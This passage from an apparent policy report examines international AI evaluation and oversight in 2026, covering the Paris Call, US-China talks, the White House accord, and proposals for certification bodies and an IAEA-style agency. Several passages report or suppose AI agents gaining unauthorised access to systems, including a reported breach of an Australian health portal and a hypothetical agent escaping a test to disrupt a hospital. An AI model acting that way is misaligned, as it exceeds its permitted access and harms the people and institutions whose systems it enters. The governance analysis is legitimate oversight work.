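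Google, Meta and xAI did not sign in Paris, and neither did any Chinese developer. Google's absence does not imply that it refuses outside testing, since the British institute was evaluating its Gemini 4 Argon model in October.

### What is new since Bletchley

The first AI safety summit produced the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. CSIS counts 29 signatories, including the United States, China and the EU. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but they left most decisions to each country. The table compares the three texts on each of the six tasks in an evaluation.

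| Task | Bletchley (2023) | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Each state, cooperating where it sees fit | Governments together, perhaps with a new institution | A joint framework, plus standards from national authorities |
| Obtaining access | Not covered | Companies grant it to qualified evaluators | Developers grant it to qualified independent experts |
| Testing | Developers | Companies and independent evaluators | Independent third parties |
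| Judging the result | Not covered | Not covered | National authorities oversee compliance |
| Acting on it | Each state, under its own policies | States might convene at thresholds | Developers can shut a model down |
| Informing others | Developers, as the context allows | Shared incident reports | Early warnings and a public repository |

The biggest changes from the 2023 Bletchley Declaration concern access to models and what happens after a test. The Bletchley signatories encouraged developers to be transparent but did not ask them to let outsiders examine a model. In September 2026 the leaders asked for independent evaluation and the access it requires. They also linked capability thresholds to a meeting of states, whereas the Bletchley signatories had planned only to continue their discussions.

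Mandatory pre-deployment testing has a partial precedent in the Bletchley summit, where some governments and companies agreed, in a statement separate from the summit's declaration, that governments should have a role in testing models before and after release. According to ABC Color, the French presidency described the Paris Call as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to an international response. This is true only in the narrow sense that companies and governments signed the same text in Paris, since 16 companies had already made their own safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024.

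The September and November declarations call for much more than the Bletchley Declaration, which required little of the governments that supported it. Fewer governments support the later declarations, and the two main home states, which both supported Bletchley, are not among them.

### Promises without a tester or a penalty

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told Stanciuc's readers that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. The signatories set no shared limits on risk. Libnanews reported that the Élysée announced no timetable or sanctions, and the Canadian technology site BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Neither declaration names a tester, a capability threshold, a budget or a penalty.

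These omissions make it easy to comply formally with the promises. A developer that gave access only to American evaluators could say that it had honoured the Paris Call, which requires experts to be qualified and independent but not foreign. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore have complied with the White House's reported request in September to keep new models from the British institute without breaking the Call. Nine days after Canada signed, Carney still called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

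Still, the earlier declarations at Bletchley and Seoul led to the International AI Safety Report and the Network, respectively. A vague text can give officials a mandate to work out the details, and 20 countries would have struggled to agree on a tester or a threshold in a few weeks. The record on enforcement is less encouraging, since the Report and the Network are limited to study and advice. The EU's power to order a model off the market came from a law the European Commission proposed in 2021, two years before Bletchley.

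Non-binding declarations may also matter in court. A state's duty to prevent harm abroad depends partly on what it knew or should have known. By signing the Bletchley Declaration, the United States and China both acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. If such harm occurred, an injured state could cite that acknowledgement as evidence that both governments knew of the danger.

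## Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, did not join either autumn declaration and have been negotiating with each other instead. They have agreed in writing to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for warnings about incidents. Neither has promised the other that it will test a particular model or share a result.

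### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seems to have seen the talks mainly as a way to steady relations, while the United States treated them as a national security issue.

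That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries when they began planning a new dialogue in 2026. The understanding involves no testing, and neither side can inspect the other's command system to check compliance. But it shows that rivals can agree on a narrow danger that threatens them both. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

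Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. He added that he did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead in the technology (AsiaOne, *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*).

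In September Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On the morning of their summit Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi stood next to him and said that AI must always remain under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

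The visit ended with nearly identical statements from the two governments, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments said they had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Neither statement defined an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

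### Shenzhen, and what is in writing

Bessent gave the most specific account of the American plans on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest either government has come to putting evaluation on the agenda. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

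Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), has only one sentence on AI, which gives Xi's own view that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel or a new round of the dialogue. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

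Bessent also announced an understanding that day that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in two ways in the same interview, once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". A small drone strike that no human had approved would break the first version but perhaps not the second. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

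| Subject | Who announced it | What is in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments | Both September statements |
| Channel for incidents | Both governments | Both September statements, without a definition of an incident |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent | His prepared speech |
| AI under human control | Xi | China's account of Shenzhen, as Xi's view |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump | Not in China's account, and no details published |
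| Humans in military decisions | Bessent | Nothing |

The United States and China sometimes disagree about what they have agreed to. In September, the White House announced that both would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and it continued to write "AI". The choice of word matters little, but the disagreement is a good reason to be careful with anything that only one government has announced.

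Trump and Xi plan to meet again around the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German market report citing the South China Morning Post, lists AI regulation among the topics.

### How the United States evaluates at home

The federal institute, CAISI, tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 Trump also ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of their hacking abilities. By the autumn the White House seemed to be moving instead towards what Trump called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

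The result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. This covers cyberattack, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems nobody meant them to enter.
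2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports some dates that the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

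Auditing a company's controls is different from evaluating its models. An auditor might confirm that a company checks every model for biological risk, as it promised, without finding out whether a particular model could help someone make a pathogen. The accord lets each company choose whether to hire a firm that also tests the model. The government has not appointed a common auditor or prescribed a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet to write the standards themselves.

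The developers set the standard, run most of the tests, choose who checks them and decide what to do about the results. The reports go to the board, and none of the four layers gives the government a right to a copy. This also weakens the American position in the talks with China. CAISI can describe its own methods to Chinese officials, but the US government can't promise them results it has no right to see.

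### How China evaluates at home

China has more binding rules for AI services than the United States has at the federal level, but China's rules mostly concern what the services show the public. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites the 2023 interim measures on generative AI and the 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content. Article 17 of the interim measures requires a safety assessment from providers whose services can sway public opinion or mobilise people. A chatbot could pass such an assessment without anyone testing whether it helps with weapons.

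China's guidance mentions loss of control over AI. The government published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in 2025, along with an action plan for global governance. According to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, these documents contain guidelines for keeping AI trustworthy and under control, and measures for technical supervision.

In China, several institutions share the work that CAISI does in the United States. They include the Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng represents, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. In February 2025, Chinese institutions presented a joint body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as their counterpart to foreign national institutes. An American official who wants to compare test methods may therefore have to work out which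 institution to contact and whether it can speak for the regulators.

China has proposed putting the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. In July 2026 it also launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Sharing models differs from testing them, and some members are wary of testing. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

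### What an arrangement between the two could contain

Neither government has published a design, but experts in both countries have suggested elements of one. A scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina, thinks a broad framework is unrealistic and proposes narrower steps: technical exchanges on evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, shared terms, and a way to communicate about incidents. These suggestions could be combined into an arrangement with three parts.

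**Each state would test its own developers' models.** Neither government's officials would enter the other country's laboratories. Each government would tell the other which kinds of danger it tests for and which body is responsible, but would keep the test questions, the model weights and most results to itself.

The United States and China could agree on danger signs, which are observations that would oblige a state to act or to warn the other. A danger sign should probably describe what a model did rather than give a score, because the Network's pilot showed that scores depend heavily on the test set-up. Two rival laboratories are more likely to agree on what "a model took over a defended test network without human help" means than on what "a model scored above 80" means. They could check that they interpret a sign in the same way by separately testing the same downloadable model on the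 same harmless tasks and comparing their findings.

**They warn each other about incidents.** In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would separate research accidents from deliberate attacks, and would quickly refer anything involving nuclear command systems to the two leaders.

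Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese company and disrupts an American hospital. American investigators see an intrusion from Chinese servers and may well take it for an attack by the Chinese state. A warning from the Chinese government could give the time the agent escaped, the addresses it used, what it was trying to do and whether it had been stopped, without revealing how the company built the model. The investigators could compare the times and addresses with the hospital's logs, but they could not confirm that the escape was an accident. A government could also call a real attack an accident, so the investigators would still have to look into the incident after receiving a warning.

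| Part | What the other state could check | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at home | Whether a released model has an ability that its home state never mentioned | That the home state tested unreleased models, and tried hard |
| Danger signs | The wording, and results on a shared downloadable model | That the other side applies them to its strongest systems |
| Incident warnings | Details that match its own networks, and cases that become public | That the other side reports everything, and that an accident was an accident |

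The United States would be able to check Chinese models more easily than China could check American ones. Many leading Chinese models have downloadable weights, so American testers can study them without permission, which Chinese testers can't do with closed American models. China would therefore have to take more on trust and might ask for something in return. Brookings lists China's access to American models and American export controls on chips among the issues the dialogue has to address.

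A warning also reveals information about the sender's AI capabilities. If the United States reports that an agent broke out of a well-protected test environment, China learns that an American developer has a model able to do so. Each side would therefore be tempted to conceal the most important incidents. The best protection against this is probably that large incidents tend to become known anyway, and the other side would then have little reason to trust later warnings from a state that had hidden one.

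Before the two governments could notify each other of incidents, each would have to learn of them. Triolo says that each needs technical staff to run the channel and a domestic system that makes major companies report incidents, and that the two need a common threshold for notifying each other. The American task force's October statement that developers must report security incidents is a start. But OpenAI's agents had been active for weeks before the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A channel between governments would not have helped until the company had noticed the activity and told someone.

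Other countries would gain less. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals, according to VOA. Under Triolo's trigger, the United States would have had no reason to tell China about the breach, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not oblige either government to tell Australia. Third countries would still benefit if the two governments caught a dangerous model early or avoided a conflict over an accident, but they would need another source of warnings.

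Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be nearly the most the two governments can agree on for now, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

### Start with democracies, or with China?

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed a different order of steps in a June 2026 essay, which *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) summarises. At home, outside testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power. The government could block or reverse a release if the testers found an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three. Internationally, democracies would coordinate their rules, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict their adversaries' access to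 them. Other countries might join later.

There is a good practical case for having a few allies set the standard. States share their most sensitive test methods only with governments they already trust, and a few allies could agree faster than a group that includes a rival. If the allies controlled the supply of advanced chips, they could offer access to countries that accepted the standard.

Ryan replies that the dangers extend beyond the coalition's borders, so verification has to reach the places where the risk is, including China. He also doubts that states will follow rules they had no part in writing, and notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits. The institutions of the nuclear age, by contrast, included rivals from early on.

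Ryan himself raises the best objection to that comparison. Negotiators spent about a decade on a system to verify the ban on biological weapons, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Software and biological work are also much easier to hide than a reactor. He concludes that governments should begin designing checks early, but the same history could support Amodei, since it suggests that a verifiable agreement with everyone could take a very long time.

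Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a group that brings governments and AI developers together, would begin with the United States and China. In *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times), he cites their 2024 nuclear understanding as a precedent and wants their talks to cover loss of control as well as misuse. He also points to the ozone agreements. In 1985 governments agreed only on common definitions and a forum for comparing data. Within about two years, after scientists had reported the ozone hole, they agreed on a binding treaty.

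The two camps have since moved closer. In September, Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries start with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. This is close to what Ryan had asked for, though Amodei may not have given up on the coalition.

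The remaining dispute is mostly about whether restricting China makes it more or less willing to cooperate. Bessent thinks that China is talking because the United States is ahead, which would be a reason to keep the lead and the chip controls that protect it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that such controls have failed to stop the spread of AI and leave less room for cooperation on safety. Recent events do not settle the dispute. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on 16 November, and Xi still met Trump three days later and called for more coordination on AI. But the meeting produced no written agreement on testing, and nobody outside the two governments knows whether China would have offered one if the chip controls had been open to negotiation.

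A coalition also needs the United States, where most of its members' frontier models come from. The Trump administration rejects international control of AI, and in September it reportedly asked two developers to withhold new models from Britain, one of its closest allies. For now, American officials are discussing an exchange of testing methods with China, while the democracies that signed the autumn declarations are organising without the United States.

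## A proposal to certify states instead of companies

Governments could also use trade to enforce rules on AI. They would agree on what a competent AI regulator must do, have auditors check each state's regulator, and restrict trade in AI with any state that fails. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states in this way. Each state would license its own developers and oversee the tests of their models, and the organization would not normally examine companies or models itself.

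The proposal leaves out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expected the serious risks to appear first in private companies, and expected arms control to take much longer. A government could exploit this exception by moving a dangerous project under its army's authority.

### How certification would work

1. A group of states founds the organisation, which writes minimum standards together with national regulators, companies and academics. The states with the most advanced AI industries might get reserved seats on its board, alongside states without such industries.
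2. Each state puts the standards into its own law and sets up a regulator to apply them.
3. The organisation audits the state. It checks whether the law matches the standards and whether the regulator can reliably enforce it.
4. Members refuse to import goods if an uncertified state's AI went into making them. They may also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to that state.
5. A state that falls short can get help. The organisation could even monitor companies for a small state that asked it to, though the state itself would still have to punish violations.

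As an example of a standard, the proposal sketches three kinds of licence. The first is for any model trained with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Before training, the developer would tell its regulator about the data, the hardware and the training method, and the developer or a third party would evaluate the risks. The second is for companies that train large models, and depends on their security and past conduct. The third is for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

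The organisation would therefore only set the standard, which is the first of the six tasks in an evaluation. The home state would obtain access, oversee the tests, judge the results and act on them. It would have to tell the organisation how it regulates, but not what its tests found. A market state would know that a competent regulator had examined a model, but might not learn what the model can do.

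States would join mainly to keep their access to other members' markets. Leading states could also keep their developers' secrets within their borders, and poorer ones would not have to pay for a full regulator. Companies might welcome a single set of minimum rules. Two of the report's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would need licences under this scheme.

Trager and colleagues also describe a stronger version, in which a state gets its certificate only after it has written the trade restrictions into its own law. This addresses the problem that punishing a rule-breaker also harms the state that does it, so each state would rather leave it to the others. With the restrictions already in law, punishment happens by default, and states would have to act together to prevent it. However, founding states would find this version harder to accept, and if one large market left, others might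 follow.

### How states already grade one another

The design borrows from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines, airports and pilots. Auditors work through standard questions, and ICAO says each question covers one of eight parts of a supervision system and one of eight subject areas. Each state's result is a percentage, and the average across 185 states was 66.3% in 2018, according to ICAO's *Safety Monitoring*.

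ICAO does not punish anyone, but the US aviation regulator checks countries against ICAO's standards itself and can ban a failing country's airlines from the United States. In shipping, the International Maritime Organization similarly audits states, and other countries' ports may refuse or detain ships from a state that does badly.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created to fight money laundering, has the most elaborate audit. Officials from several countries examine another country's system, and the country has to prove that it works, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. They give two sets of grades:

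- For each of 40 recommendations, they rate the country's rules as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. FinIntegrity explains that "largely compliant" allows only minor shortcomings, while "non-compliant" means major ones.
- For each of 11 outcomes, they judge whether the system works in practice. The lowest grade means that the country achieves the outcome to a negligible extent or not at all, according to the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission.

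FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on its public "grey list", which commits the country to an action plan with deadlines. It put Côte d'Ivoire on the list in October 2024. The government then tightened its supervision of banks, made it easier to find out who owns a company, and investigated and prosecuted more cases. FATF judged the plan substantially complete in June 2026, sent a team to verify the reforms, and took the country off the list on 30 October, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

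Grey-listing makes foreign banks more cautious, even though it doesn't forbid any transactions. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimates that listed countries lose banking and capital inflows worth 1.3–2.6% of their quarterly output, and recover only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list. The study found a sharp drop in flows between the periods just before and just after FATF published its decisions, even though banks may start pulling back during an evaluation.

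These results show that a bad grade can hurt a country even without a treaty or a formal ban. Lagarda and Verastegui did not measure whether the grades reduce crime. Trager and colleagues write that the share of countries satisfying FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But CoinGeek reports that FATF put effectiveness at only 21%, which means many governments had adopted the right rules without getting the results.

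Lagarda and Verastegui also found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. In the least developed countries, FATF's assessors rated 84% of outcomes as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. An AI version could likewise punish Kenya for having a weak regulator, although no Kenyan company trains a frontier model. Monitoring by the organisation would help with this if someone funded it.

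### If the United States and China stay out

The proposal assumed that leading AI states would soon have licensing and liability laws, and that the United States and China would build capable regulators. The United States has instead chosen a voluntary accord under which companies pick their own auditors. It would fail the standard sketched in the proposal if the organisation applied that standard today.

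*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few "major players" could still start by agreeing on standards and using their trade policies to draw in the rest. Such pressure depends on the group including states that others need. FATF's lists hurt because the countries behind them are home to many of the banks that everyone else needs, and an aviation ban hurts because airlines want to fly to the United States. In AI, the two states that other countries depend on most would be outside the group.

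If the 20 countries behind the September call founded the organisation without the United States and China, they could enforce its rules only by refusing goods made with American and Chinese AI, including much of the software their own companies use. This would probably hurt them more than it would hurt the United States, which could also retaliate. They could put pressure on a smaller state that hoped to build its own frontier models, but such states don't pose most of the danger now.

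If the United States joined and China did not, the threat would be much more credible, and the organisation would look like the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed. China might still refuse. Some governments accept isolation. In October 2026, Iran, North Korea and Myanmar were still on FATF's black list, the more severe of its two lists, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

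A more encouraging precedent is that the US government submits to peer review where it helped to write the rules and benefits from other countries following them. The Tribune reports that in October FATF also adopted an evaluation of the United States, due for publication in December.

### Can an auditor judge a secret test?

An auditor can read a law, count a regulator's staff and check that the regulator has the power to stop a model's release. The auditor will find it much harder to judge the regulator's test of whether a model can help people make biological weapons, because the regulator will not want to show the test to foreigners.

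Trager and colleagues designed the system around this problem. Testing within each country creates a "firewall" between developers' secrets and the international staff. They say auditors can assess some tests without seeing those secrets, such as a test of whether a model gives instructions for terrorism. For more sensitive material, they suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets only a few staff see foreign intelligence and punishes leaks. They accept that leading states will probably still withhold some information. The organisation could then adopt a standard on a state's recommendation without hearing the technical reason, but other members would have to trust that state.

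FATF's gap between rules and results suggests that the auditors would often certify states with good laws but weak testing. The problem could be worse in AI. Assessors of a money-laundering system can count investigations and convictions, but AI catastrophes are rare, so a country might go years without one even if its regulator's tests were poor.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* comes close to scoring states, with grades from S at the top to D. For AI agents, a state gets a B if it has any policy specific to them. An A also requires regulatory action and rules on permissions or human oversight. The grades are based on public searches, so they are weak evidence of how well a regulator tests in private.

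A practical exam might work better, though the proposal does not include one. The organisation could give every regulator the same downloadable model, altered to contain a hidden but harmless flaw, and see which regulators found it. This would measure a regulator's skill without exposing its methods, but it would not show whether the regulator was equally thorough when evaluating models from its own country's most valuable company.

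### Can the standards keep pace?

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. They point out that 52 governments negotiated the treaty that created ICAO in about a month in 1944. Governments have held several AI summits since 2023 without founding such a body.

The organisation might update its standards quickly if it were a private body or a public-private partnership instead of a UN agency. Its computing threshold would need to change regularly, because better methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations. Regulators could track these improvements without seeing the methods, by comparing the computing power each model used with its scores.

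After a new standard is written, every member has to apply it and auditors have to check that they have. FATF's current round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. Countries get three years to carry out the main recommendations, according to FATF (2026). If AI audits followed that timetable, regulators would be certified on the skill they had shown with models several generations old. The organisation would need something closer to the continuous monitoring that ICAO already does for aviation.

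### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can copy a file across a border. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export rules would have to evolve. Their main answer is to act before training, when regulators can find a developer because it still needs thousands of chips. This works only where a state cooperates or cannot get enough chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, describes extensive chip smuggling despite American controls.

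Once a developer in an uncertified state has published a model's weights, an import ban would mostly restrain businesses that obey the law. Even they might struggle to comply. A German carmaker, for example, may never know that a supplier used an uncertified model to write the software in a part. In the United States, policymakers have considered measures that could amount to a ban on Chinese open models. The Atlantic Council argues that such a ban would be short-sighted.

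The leak also weakens the legal case. World Trade Organization rules allow trade restrictions that protect life or essential security, but a restriction may have to pass a "necessity test". Judges weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think their restrictions would probably pass if they were effective. A country that objected could argue that a ban contributes little to safety when people can download the banned models for free.

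### Later versions of the idea

The US government tried the export half of the scheme alone. In January 2025 it issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and extended some form of chip restriction to all but 18 of them. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries in the middle tier might work together to build their own AI supply, or turn to open models to escape American control. A certification body could provoke the same reaction if its members seemed to be judging countries by their loyalty instead of their regulation.

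Other proposals keep the peer review but apply it more narrowly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes up a suggestion by Heim and colleagues that states could copy FATF to coordinate their oversight of computing power. Cloud companies would check who their customers are, much as banks do, and governments would review each other's enforcement without a formal treaty. States would have to do less than under full certification, and computing power is easier to measure than the quality of a secret test. But governments would learn only who was training a large model, and somebody would still have to evaluate the model.

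*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems instead of states. Accredited private bodies would issue the certificates, and existing international accreditation networks would help other countries recognise them. Companies would take part because a certificate would open foreign markets to them and spare them repeated checks. A company could earn a certificate even if its home government had no AI law, which would suit American developers. For catastrophic risk, however, a certificate would imply more assurance than the tests can support.

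## Proposals for an international body that tests or inspects

Under certification, each home state would still test its own developers' models. Other researchers want an international body to arrange the tests, or to inspect the chips and data centres that developers use for training. Governments have not adopted any of the four designs in the table.

| Design | Who tests | Who decides | What follows |
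|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation consortium (2023) | Independent evaluators, chosen by the consortium | Evaluators recommend, developers and regulators act | A coordinated response, such as a joint pause |
| Agency on the nuclear model (2024) | National institutes, perhaps later the agency | National regulators judge models, the agency judges states | A state that breaks the rules loses access to advanced chips |
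| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | National institutes | National institutes | The state must have development paused |
| Agreement to prevent superintelligence (2025) | A joint technical body | The United States and China | A ban on large training runs, whatever the tests find |

### A consortium of evaluators

In 2023, few organisations outside the AI companies tested models for large-scale dangers. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues listed six such organisations in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023). They worried that letting developers choose their evaluators would start a race to the bottom in standards, and that half the evaluators might study deception while nobody studied other risks. They proposed a consortium of developers and evaluators.

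1. A developer applies to the consortium before it trains a model.
2. The consortium decides, mainly from the planned computing power, whether the model will be at the frontier or resemble models that evaluators already understand.
3. It assigns the tests to accredited evaluators according to their strengths, so the developer cannot choose.
4. If the model is at the frontier, evaluators keep probing it during training for abilities nobody expected.
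5. Each evaluator writes a report and recommends approving or rejecting the model.
6. If an evaluator finds a new danger, the consortium quickly tells the other evaluators and developers and coordinates what they do. They might all pause work on any model that could have the same ability.

The consortium would have no government authority, so a joint pause would depend on the developers keeping their word. It would also have to fix the price of the tests, which could conflict with American antitrust law. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted to hide the evaluators' identities from developers, so that fear of losing future work would not lead an evaluator to approve a model. They doubted that this was realistic in a field where most people know each other.

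Even in 2023, they expected that the British government's new AI taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, might take over part of the role. National institutes have since done much of this testing and share methods through the Network. But the choice of evaluator remains a problem, because each company still picks its own auditor under the White House accord.

### An agency on the nuclear model

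The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn civilian material into weapons. These checks are called safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors visit to check the declaration. They also interview staff and use cameras and sensors to watch sites between visits. If intelligence suggests that a declaration is incomplete, the agency can demand a special inspection, as it did over undeclared plutonium in North Korea.

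A separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, gives states a strong reason to accept the inspections. It forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with the safeguards.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes AI counterparts to both the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor whether companies and data centres follow them, and help poorer countries benefit from AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply. Unlike certification bodies, which assess a state's regulator, the agency would assess individual companies and computing clusters, though Belfield considers this a difference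 of degree.

National regulators would remain in charge of individual models. They would ask a developer for a risk assessment before a large training run, and developers might eventually need their approval for both the run and the model's release. The international agency would start by checking that companies had published the safety policies they promised and were following them. It would then monitor chips remotely, and finally visit data centres.

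The threat to withhold chips could be powerful because chips go out of date within a few years, so a developer cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. Withholding them would also affect few ordinary buyers, since advanced AI chips are fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield notes that each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

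### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Critics of comparing AI to nuclear material say that AI is software, which nobody can guard like uranium. Belfield answers that training is very physical, because it takes expensive chips and enormous amounts of electricity. This is a good answer for training, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, unlike plutonium.

An inspector can weigh nuclear material and check the result against the state's records. Counting AI chips shows roughly how large a model someone could train, but an international agency would need evaluations to find out whether the model could help a terrorist make a pathogen.

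Nuclear inspectors also look for a fairly clear offence, the diversion of material from power stations to weapons. The same AI model can help both a doctor and an attacker, so inspectors could confirm that a developer had followed the rules for a training run and still not know how people would use the model.

The comparison is weakest on who would face inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, keep their weapons and exempts them from the full inspections that other members must accept. An AI agency would have to inspect those two countries before any others. Belfield thought an agency of American allies without China was more likely, because of general hostility, China's objection to the chip controls and fears of espionage. Such an agency would leave out China, one of the two main home states, and could use its chip controls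 only to slow China down.

Critics also argue that states agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about the danger from AI. Belfield replied that the main governments already saw frontier models as a possible threat to national security, and that evaluations would supply more evidence. Governments now have more evidence, as Belfield expected, but the United States has rejected international control of AI.

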